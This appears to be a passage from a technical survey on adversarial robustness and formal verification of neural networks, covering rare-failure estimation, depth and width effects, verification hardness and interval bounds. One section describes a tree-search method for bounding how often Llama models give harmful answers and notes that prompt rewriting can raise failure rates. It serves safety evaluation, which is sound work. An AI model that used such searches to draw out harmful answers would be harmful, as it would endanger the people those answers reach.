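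If no failure exists, the levels would never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the search when the estimate falls below a threshold and report a failure rate of zero. In one experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. Random noise causes the linear classifier with 784 weights to fail less than once in 10²⁰⁰ trials, so splitting with this threshold would report zero even though an attack succeeds immediately. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be appropriate against a deliberate adversary.

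### Harmful answers from language models

A language model chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can give many different answers to one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues estimate the chance that an answer is harmful. They first apply plain sampling to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. In one setting, none of the answers was harmful, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 0.052, which corresponds to about 70 harmless answers.

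To raise the lower limit above zero, they treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its branch. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01 have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If those three tokens are harmful, every longer answer that begins with them also counts as harmful, so the search can stop there and add 1 in 10,000 to the total. The total never exceeds the true probability of a harmful answer, because the search counts each harmful branch only once and any branches it has missed could only raise the total.

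The tree is far too large to explore fully, so the search needs guidance. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal values for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and use the average difference to choose promising branches. If this guidance is poor, the lower limit will be smaller but still valid. In the setting where sampling had found nothing, the search proved that the model gives a harmful answer at least once in about 2.4 million attempts.

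These limits can be very loose. For a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling found harmful content in 8.6% of answers, while the tree search proved only that the rate is at least about 4 in a billion. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 2.4% was much more informative, though it holds only with 95% confidence. The tree search is most useful when harmful answers are too rare for sampling to find.

A lower limit on the failure rate can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The upper limit still has to come from sampling, and reducing it to one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million answers without a failure.

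The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities and a reliable test for harm. In most of the experiments, the test was a list of forbidden words, so an answer that began with a warning still counted as harmful if it later used one of them. The experiments limited answers to 128 tokens and considered only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Each result applies to a single prompt, and a user who can rewrite the prompt can search for one with a much higher failure rate.

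## Whether deeper networks are less robust in experiments

Some experiments have found that adding layers lowers accuracy under attack, and others have found the reverse. Much of the disagreement arises because the number of parameters, the training method or the strength of the attack changed along with depth.

### Adding layers to an adversarially trained network

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of a residual network. Each block in such a network has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the layers inside. The researchers started with WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and 10 times the basic width. Its 15 blocks form three stages of five, and each block has two convolutional layers.

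Huang and colleagues gave each of a network's three stages one, three, five, seven or nine blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks with a 20-step PGD attack at a radius of 8/255. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points, depending on how the blocks were distributed across the stages.

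Removing blocks from either of the first two stages of the standard network lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and its robust accuracy was about 54%. The standard network ranked 45th, with about 52%.

In these results, the harm came from extra capacity near the output, and nothing shows that depth was harmful. The winning network is slightly deeper than the standard one, with 17 blocks and 38 layers. It has only half as many parameters, because the number of filters doubles from stage to stage, so a block in the last stage has about 16 times as many parameters as one in the first.

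Making the last stage narrower had a similar effect. With its width cut from 10 to 4, the network reached 55.0% with 17 million parameters. Huang and colleagues then scaled this design up and down. Going from 1 million to 17 million parameters raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points, but going from 17 million to 68 million added only 0.4.

They also measured how far PGD moved each block's output relative to the change in the input. This sensitivity rose from block to block within a stage, as the amplification argument predicts, but dropped at the start of the next stage. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but not more robust.

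The ranking of the 125 networks is based on PGD, an attack that usually overestimates robustness compared with AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues ran both attacks on their 68-million-parameter design and on a conventional network of similar size. Their design scored 2.3 points higher under PGD but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. With a different training method, the difference was about 1.6 points under both attacks. The use of a weaker attack is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 6-point spread, but it could change the order of networks with similar scores.

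The choice of when to stop training matters as much as these design changes. The conventional network scored 49.2% under AutoAttack at its best point during training and 46.1% at the end.

### Width and the strength of adversarial training

Robust accuracy requires a prediction to be both correct and stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separate these conditions and measure the share of images whose prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. They call this share perturbation stability, a name Zhu and colleagues use for a different measure. In Wu and Chen's measure, a higher value means a more robust network.

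Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues designed to balance clean error against stability. The setting λ controls the weight on stability. The first three rows of the table use the same λ for every width, and the last three use the λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable predictions | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
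|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the same λ, extra width raised clean accuracy but lowered stability, and the widest network was slightly less robust than the middle one. With λ tuned for each width, the difference in stability disappeared and the widest network was the most robust. Wide networks had therefore seemed weaker because earlier researchers, to save computation, tuned λ on small networks and reused the value on large ones. Trying six values on the widest network took 192 GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues developed a method that adjusts λ during training, which took 50 hours and worked as well.

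In their results, the networks of width 5 and width 10 both classify 82.8% of clean images correctly when λ is 9 for the narrower network and 15 for the wider one. Under attack, the wider network classifies 56.0% correctly and the narrower one 55.3%. This is a small gain for about four times as many parameters, so it only weakly supports the view that robustness needs large networks.

Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the lower stability. They prove that in very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training, the steepest slope near an input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that wider or deeper networks have steeper slopes, although wider networks did in their measurements.

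### Depth without adversarial training

Evidence against depth is stronger for networks with ordinary training. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) treats each layer as a step in time and measures how far two nearly identical inputs drift apart. The measure, called the "susceptibility ratio", is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input, under an attack with five gradient steps. Kent trained the networks on photographs of 101 kinds of food and attacked only images that every trained network classified correctly. This removes differences in clean accuracy from the comparison but favours easy images.

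In residual networks, the ratio changed little with depth. It rose 8%, from 781 for ResNet-18 to 847 for ResNet-152, which has more than eight times as many layers. In convolutional networks without shortcuts, the ratio rose from 579 with two layers to 3,163 with 32, then fell to 2,046 with 64. The number of filters per layer had no clear effect.

A plain network with four layers, which had a ratio of 1,470, was more sensitive than a residual network with 152 layers. The number of layers therefore predicts sensitivity poorly across different designs. Shortcut connections may explain the difference, but the residual networks also shrink the image at several stages, while the plain ones do so only at the start.

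Before training, the ratio was about 146 times as high in plain networks with 32 layers as in those with two. After training it was only 5.5 times as high, so a theory based on random weights would greatly exaggerate the effect of depth in these networks. The ratio depends on the scale of the scores, but Kent also measured accuracy under attack, which fell as the ratio rose (with a correlation of −0.91 at one radius), so the deeper plain networks were also easier to fool.

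Depth can also have opposite effects on different data. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST and on network intrusion detection, in which a model labels traffic as harmless or malicious from 78 features. It attacked the networks with FGSM, and the table gives results at a radius of 0.1.

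| Hidden layers | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, accuracy under FGSM | Malicious traffic detected under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 35.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 47.9% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 50.1% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

Every network detected at least 99.9% of the malicious traffic without an attack, but the deepest network missed all of it under attack. On MNIST, the network with one hidden layer did worst at this radius and at 0.08, though the networks differed little at radii up to 0.06.

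elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the contrast to the number of inputs. They argue that even a shallow image classifier is easy to attack because it has 784 inputs, while a small set of traffic features protects a shallow network until extra layers make it more complex. The number of parameters offers another explanation. Going from one hidden layer to five increased the MNIST network from about 51,000 parameters to 199,000, a factor of four. The intrusion detector grew from about 5,000 to 153,000, a factor of 30. The MNIST networks were also poorly fitted, since ordinary fully connected networks exceed 97% clean accuracy on that task.

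FGSM is a weak attack, which could have affected both results. On MNIST, the deeper networks may have seemed more robust because vanishing gradients made the attack less effective. In intrusion detection, the five-layer network had already failed completely, so a stronger attack could only narrow the gap by making the shallow networks do worse.

In a larger study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) addressed part of this problem by testing about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors with FGSM and two multi-step attacks. Each attack's average success rate rose with depth, so the use of a single step does not explain the trend. But all three attacks use the network's gradient. They found ReLU networks the most robust and attribute this to gradient masking, which also made several defences look robust until Athalye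 and colleagues broke them. A gradient-free attack might therefore succeed more often than these three did against the shallow ReLU networks.

They also compared adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers to a network that had one and was not adversarially trained. At a radius of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the shallow network, but more than 50% and 60% of the time on the deep ones. However, the shallow network used 30 features while the deep ones used all 123, and attacks in the same study generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose above 30. The comparison therefore favours fewer layers and fewer features together, and does not isolate the effect of depth.

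A different way of training can reverse the effect of depth. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before training the next. They trained each layer to make the distance between examples of different classes a chosen multiple of the distance between examples of the same class. They then tested predictions from each of three hidden layers on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Predictions from deeper layers were more accurate on clean images, and their accuracy fell more slowly under both FGSM and random noise.

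This is evidence that sensitivity need not build up with depth, but the attack was again weak. The units used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and can hide the gradient. Testing with noise does not depend on the gradient, but noise is much easier to withstand than an attack.

### Linear classifiers and other shallow models under attack

On photographs, most shallow models have lower robust accuracy than robust deep networks because their clean accuracy is already low, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Linear classifiers and nearest-neighbour rules that work directly on pixels label fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best deep networks classify over 70% correctly even under AutoAttack.

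RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, lists no linear classifier, nearest-neighbour rule or tree ensemble for CIFAR-10. The closest entry to a shallow model is a five-layer convolutional network with 44.7% clean accuracy and 32.6% robust accuracy. It keeps 73% of its correct answers under attack, while the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues keeps only 51%. Comparing these two percentages is misleading, because the images that an inaccurate model gets right are likely to be easy ones. The larger network has higher robust accuracy, at 44.0%. The small network was also trained to be easy to verify, so its low clean accuracy is not due to its size alone.

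A comparison on MNIST is fairer, because simple models can be accurate there. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression fell to about 1% accuracy at a radius of 0.25, even though it only had to tell 3s from 7s. Mądry and colleagues' network had to recognise all ten digits. At the larger radius of 0.3, it kept 93.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 89.3% under PGD with more steps and restarts. Only the deep network had adversarial training, though, so the gap reflects the training as well as the model.

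A linear support vector machine (SVM) also classifies by a weighted sum, so the exact formula for a linear classifier's radius applies to it. An SVM chooses weights that keep the boundary far from the nearest training examples, usually in Euclidean distance. This gives limited protection when an attacker can change every pixel. With 784 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 2.8 guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

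A nearest-neighbour rule can be robust if the classes are far apart. Suppose an image's closest training example is a 3 at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, and the closest example of any other digit is at 0.7. Changing the image by r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r, so the prediction stays the same for any r below 0.2. On photographs, the rule's weakness is its low accuracy even on unaltered images.

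Tree ensembles need a different kind of attack. Their output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction to follow. The trees can still be vulnerable, because if a pixel lies just below the threshold of a yes-or-no test, a tiny increase sends the image down another branch. An attacker can look for a combination of such changes that alters the vote. Accuracy under a gradient attack therefore does not show whether a tree ensemble is more robust than a deep network.

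Intrusion detection offers the best case for shallow models. With 30 features and ordinary training, elShehaby and Matrawy's network with one hidden layer has 99.94% clean accuracy, and their deeper networks are at most 0.06 percentage points more accurate. This task is so easy that extra layers can add almost no accuracy.

### What more parameters, data and computing buy

Several groups have submitted networks of different sizes to RobustBench with the same training recipe. The table shows two such recipes, which differ in the number of synthetic images they add to CIFAR-10. In each WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

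| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-106-16 | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| 100 million | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| 100 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |

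With 100 million synthetic images, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the larger network is 4.9 points more robust. This is good evidence that robustness requires more capacity than accuracy does.

WideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-106-16 have the same width and differ by only 0.04 points in clean accuracy. The deeper network has 36 more layers, and its robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher. This difference could be due to chance, since CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points. But the comparison shows no sign that depth reduces robustness, even under a strong attack, and it is the clearest evidence that extra layers don't necessarily make a network fragile.

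Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of size and data more systematically. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that combines performance on clean and attacked images. For perfect synthetic images, it is

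L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third, E, is the error that remains however large both become.

Extra computing is best used to increase network size (N) and the amount of data (D) at similar rates. According to the fitted exponents, 100 times the computing is best used on a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as much data. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. With the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more data. It had 71.6% robust accuracy, up from 70.7%, and nearly the same clean accuracy. The smaller network was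 also deeper, with 82 layers instead of 70, but half as wide.

Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images, and it still led RobustBench in April 2026. A modified version with an extra filtering step scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader is a WideResNet-70-16 with 42.7% robust accuracy.

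Further scaling would improve robust accuracy slowly. By the formula, it levels off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

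The test itself may cause part of the remaining error. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. If people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or created a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that no model, deep or shallow, should be expected to reach 100% robust accuracy at this radius.

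The formula covers one family of networks on one set of small images, and its constants may not apply to other kinds of model. Within that family, it supports the view that robustness needs capacity, although a large network trained on too little data wastes much of its capacity.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A fair test of depth has to keep the number of parameters constant. In a WideResNet, this number grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the width, so doubling the depth means cutting the width by about 30%. Two RobustBench networks trained with the same recipe and no added data come close to meeting this condition. WideResNet-34-20 has 85.6% clean accuracy and 56.8% robust accuracy, while WideResNet-70-16 has 85.3% and 57.1%. The second network is twice as deep and narrower, but still has about 40% more parameters. The difference in robust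 accuracy is again too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers would also need to use the same data and computing for every network and tune λ and the stopping point separately for each depth. A shared λ can make a network look weaker than it is, as Wu and colleagues' results show. The researchers could then plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for each depth and compare the curves where clean accuracy is equal. They would need several training runs per network, since the standard deviation across runs in Wu and colleagues' TRADES experiments was as high as 0.45 points for robust accuracy and 0.80 points for clean accuracy.

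The experiment should test each network with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack at several radii, because vanishing gradients would make the deeper networks look more robust than they are. Comparing plain and residual networks would test whether shortcut connections prevent the harm that Kent measured. If depth lowered robust accuracy in both kinds, that would strongly support the view that depth makes networks fragile. If it did so only in plain networks, the cause would be how signals pass through the layers rather than the number of layers.

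To include shallow models, the experiment would need a task on which they match deep networks on clean data, such as intrusion detection or telling two digits apart. All the models would have to use the same features, and the attacks on nearest-neighbour rules and tree ensembles could not rely on gradients.

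## Why deep and large networks are harder to verify

A network that withstands every known attack can still be impossible to verify in a reasonable time. In the worst case, this is true even of a network with a single hidden layer. In practice, though, verifiers do much better on small and shallow networks, because these have fewer unstable units and fewer layers in which the computed bounds can loosen.

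### Hard problems fit in one hidden layer

Finding an input that breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved using 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with rules such as "A or B or C" and "A or not B or C". NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class in the worst case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

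The network that Katz and colleagues used to prove verification NP-complete needs only one hidden layer but has more outputs than inputs. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange also proved NP-completeness for networks with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that verification is still hard when such networks have a single output. This holds for any region in which every input can vary, however slightly, so reducing the perturbation radius does not remove the worst-case hardness.

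Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that is easy to follow. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and the negation of x is 1 − x. For a rule whose three parts have values a, b and c, the network has four hidden units:

ReLU(a − ½),  ReLU(b − ½),  ReLU(c − ½),  ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

The output adds two thirds of the unit for each of a, b and c, and subtracts the unit for their average. If k of the three parts are true, the single units add k/3 and the average unit subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the rule contributes ⅓. If none is true, all four units are off and the rule contributes nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the highest possible output is a third of the largest number of rules that a single choice of values can satisfy.

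For example, three variables allow eight rules, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every choice of values breaks exactly one of the eight, so the output of the 32-unit network never exceeds 7/3, or about 2.33. For eight rules that have a solution, the output would reach 8/3, or about 2.67. A verifier that proves the output stays below 2.5 therefore also proves that no solution exists. The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark of this type, which Kaulen and colleagues list as "sat-relu".

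To show that the difficulty of verifying such networks does not depend on exact weights, Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The proof uses puzzles in which either some choice of values satisfies every rule or every choice breaks at least 10% of them. Telling the two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard. The difference in the network's highest output between the two kinds grows with the number of rules, so the noise is very unlikely to hide it. With 64 rules, the chance that noise changes the correct answer is below 0.04%. Therefore, no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time on every noisy network of this kind, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

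A counterexample is always short because it is a single input, but no known type of proof is short for every safe network. This is why certificates such as the one for ACAS Xu can be so large.

Tree ensembles are also hard to verify in the worst case. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every clause in a formula, where each clause lists three conditions and at least one must be true. For each clause, a small tree can test the three conditions and output 1 if any of them is true. The sum of the trees' outputs can reach the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied, so a program that finds the highest possible sum solves 3-SAT. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding adversarial examples for tree ensembles is NP-hard.

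A nearest-neighbour rule that copies the label of the single closest training example, by Euclidean distance, can be verified exactly with linear programs. For each training example from another class, linear inequalities describe the inputs that are closer to it than to any example of the predicted class. A linear program finds the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches those inputs, and the minimum over all such examples is the exact robustness radius. On MNIST this could take about 54,000 linear programs, but the time grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Linear classifiers and this nearest-neighbour rule are therefore easier to verify in the worst case than tree ensembles and networks with one hidden layer.

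### What extra layers add in the worst case

Networks with one hidden layer are hard to verify only if the number of inputs can grow. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that the time to verify a shallow ReLU network grows polynomially with the number of units if everything else stays fixed. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space, and together these boundaries divide the space into regions where the network is linear. The verifier lists these regions and solves one linear program in each.

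Each layer of a deeper network can divide the regions created by the previous layer. A network with d inputs and H hidden layers of n units has at most about n^(Hd) regions, ignoring constant factors (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*).

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The 50 units in a layer can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, so six layers allow at most 2.4 million to the sixth power, or about 10³⁸. If all 300 units were in one hidden layer, there would be at most about 20 billion regions. A verifier does not have to check every region. Reluplex, for example, needed only 548,496 splits for its 50-hour proof.

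The effect of depth is clearest in networks with a single input. With one hidden layer of 40 ReLU units, the graph of the network's output has at most 41 straight pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. The same 40 units arranged in 20 layers of two can produce over a million pieces, because each layer can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so each additional layer that applies it doubles the number of pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input if the number of layers can grow.

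Under a standard assumption, no verifier can be fast whenever the number of inputs is small, even for networks with one hidden layer. Fast here means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. Each further layer moves the problem up a level in the W-hierarchy, a series of problem classes that researchers believe to be increasingly hard.

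The exact Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. According to Froese and colleagues, computing it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and even estimating it within a constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two. This makes it hard to tell how far the product of the layers' norms exceeds a network's true sensitivity.

The type of network can matter more than its depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that smooth units such as tanh make verification at least as hard as ReLU units do. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites harder cases. Quantised networks store numbers with few bits, and verifying properties of those bits is PSPACE-hard, so it is probably harder than NP-complete problems. For some networks that take graphs as input, verification is undecidable,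 so no program can settle every case.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* says that a complete verifier "must use worst-case exponential Branch-and-Bound", which is a stronger claim than NP-completeness supports. Until October 2026, researchers who wanted to reach such a conclusion usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

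The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, also with a Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the main part of OpenAI's running time as

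2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. For a million variables, the exponent is about 710,000 times C. Trying every choice of values takes 2^1,000,000 steps, so the formula promises a saving at this size only if C is below about 1.4.

Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) are no longer supported, including one on verification. In a September 2026 revision, Froese and colleagues showed that if ETH is true, listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible verification method. Fortnow points out that such bounds do not become false when the hypothesis does, but this one now needs a different justification. The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH.

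In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For a problem of size n, it rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(n^c) steps for some c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms are not that fast. Brunner and colleagues prove that the limit carries over to any problem that can express 3-SAT without becoming much larger. Soltanalian's network qualifies because it has four units per rule. If the older hypothesis is true, no exact verifier can always finish within 2^(N^0.99) steps on networks with one hidden layer and N units, so worst-case verification would still take nearly exponential time.

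No published verifier appears to have become faster because of the new algorithms. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) extracts the constants from OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per variable, the algorithm's guaranteed running time beats trying every choice only when the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that the algorithm tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory.

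Even a practical version of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm might not help with verification. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Rewriting neural network verification as 3-SAT is likely to have the same problem. Suppose a network has 79,510 parameters and 50 unstable units. Case splitting has to check at most 2⁵⁰ cases, but expressing the network's arithmetic as logical rules could take hundreds of variables per weight, or tens of millions in all. To match case splitting, the 3-SAT algorithm would need an exponent hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the number of variables.

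Practical programs for 3-SAT use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each dead end, the program works out which combination of choices caused it and avoids that combination from then on. In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the ETH-refuting algorithm "will never beat" CDCL. Some verifiers already use CDCL. Kaulen and colleagues describe NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, as combining CDCL with bounds on the network.

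A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would make it possible to verify ReLU networks exactly in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

### How the number of cases grows in practice

A set of k unstable units can be on or off in up to 2^k combinations. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) reports that only about 1% of units are unstable for the networks and radii that researchers typically study. But 1% is 50 units in a network of 5,000 and 1,000 units in a network of 100,000, so a larger network can have far more combinations even if the share of unstable units stays the same.

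β-CROWN took 118 seconds per property on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, examining about 1,800 cases a second. At that rate, checking every active/inactive combination of 30 unstable units would take a week, and 40 units would take about 20 years.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by closing a case as soon as its bound rules out a violation. If the bounds are tight enough to close every case after 15 splits, there are at most about 33,000 cases, which would take about 19 seconds. This holds whether the network has 50 unstable units or 1,000. If looser bounds require 25 splits, there could be 34 million cases, which would take over five hours. How tight the bounds are can therefore matter more than the number of unstable units.

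Extra layers tend to loosen the verifier's bounds and increase the number of units that could be either on or off. When the bounds on one layer's units are loose, more units in the next layer appear able to be in either state. The verifier has to relax or split each of these, and relaxing them loosens the bounds on the following layer.

### How interval bounds loosen with width and depth

IBP bounds each unit separately, so effects that should cancel add up instead. Suppose one input reaches the output by two routes, with total weights of 3 and −1. Changing the input by 1 changes the output by 2, but IBP allows for a change of 3 + 1 = 4. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of IBP's interval, so a tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. In this example, the tightness is 2/4 = 0.5.

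Their theory starts with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. If every input can change by ε, the half-widths of the output intervals are

best possible: |W_L × … × W₁| ε
IBP: (|W_L| × … × |W₁|) ε

where ε stands for a list with the same radius for every input. IBP removes the minus signs before multiplying the weight tables, so it loses all the cancellation between them.

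Before training, the weights are random, and the routes through a layer of w units mostly cancel. The true effect grows roughly with √w, while IBP's total grows with w. For two layers of weights with w units between them, the tightness is approximately

τ ≈ √(π/(2w))

For a width of 500, this is 0.056, so IBP's interval is about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the width halves the tightness.

Depth has a much larger effect. With L layers, the tightness is at most τ^⌊L/2⌋. For seven layers of width 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so IBP's interval is over 5,000 times too wide. Two more layers would reduce the limit by another factor of 18.

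Changing the scale of the starting weights does not make IBP more precise relative to the true range, because it changes both intervals by the same factor. This applies even to smaller starting weights, which made deep networks less sensitive in the theoretical analysis of Zhu and colleagues. ReLUs improve tightness slightly, by a factor of about 1.4 in a wide network with one hidden layer. When Mao and colleagues measured ReLU networks with random weights, tightness fell with width and depth as the theory predicts.

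Training can make the bounds tighter, but only by restricting the network. For a two-layer linear network, interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If every weight is also non-zero, this limits how inputs can affect outputs. For example, suppose brightening one pixel raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog". Then brightening any other pixel that raises the "cat" score must also raise the "dog" score. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 input-output effects, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen independently.

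For trained ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness for very small changes to each image. On a small MNIST network, their measurement differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05, the training radius, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. The table gives results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

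| Training method | Use of interval bounds in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | None | 81.2% | Not reported | 0.001 |
| COLT | None | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| IBP-R | Weak penalty | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR | On a small part of the region | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP | On the whole region | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |

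After adversarial training, IBP's intervals were about 1,000 times too wide, so IBP could prove very little about the network even if it was robust. Training with IBP raised tightness to 0.803, but clean accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. Very tight intervals were unnecessary at this radius. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, since a more precise verifier can make up for loose intervals. Tightness was more useful at 8/255, where IBP training reached a tightness of 0.977 and certified 31.0% of images, while IBP-R reached 0.124 and certified 27.9%.

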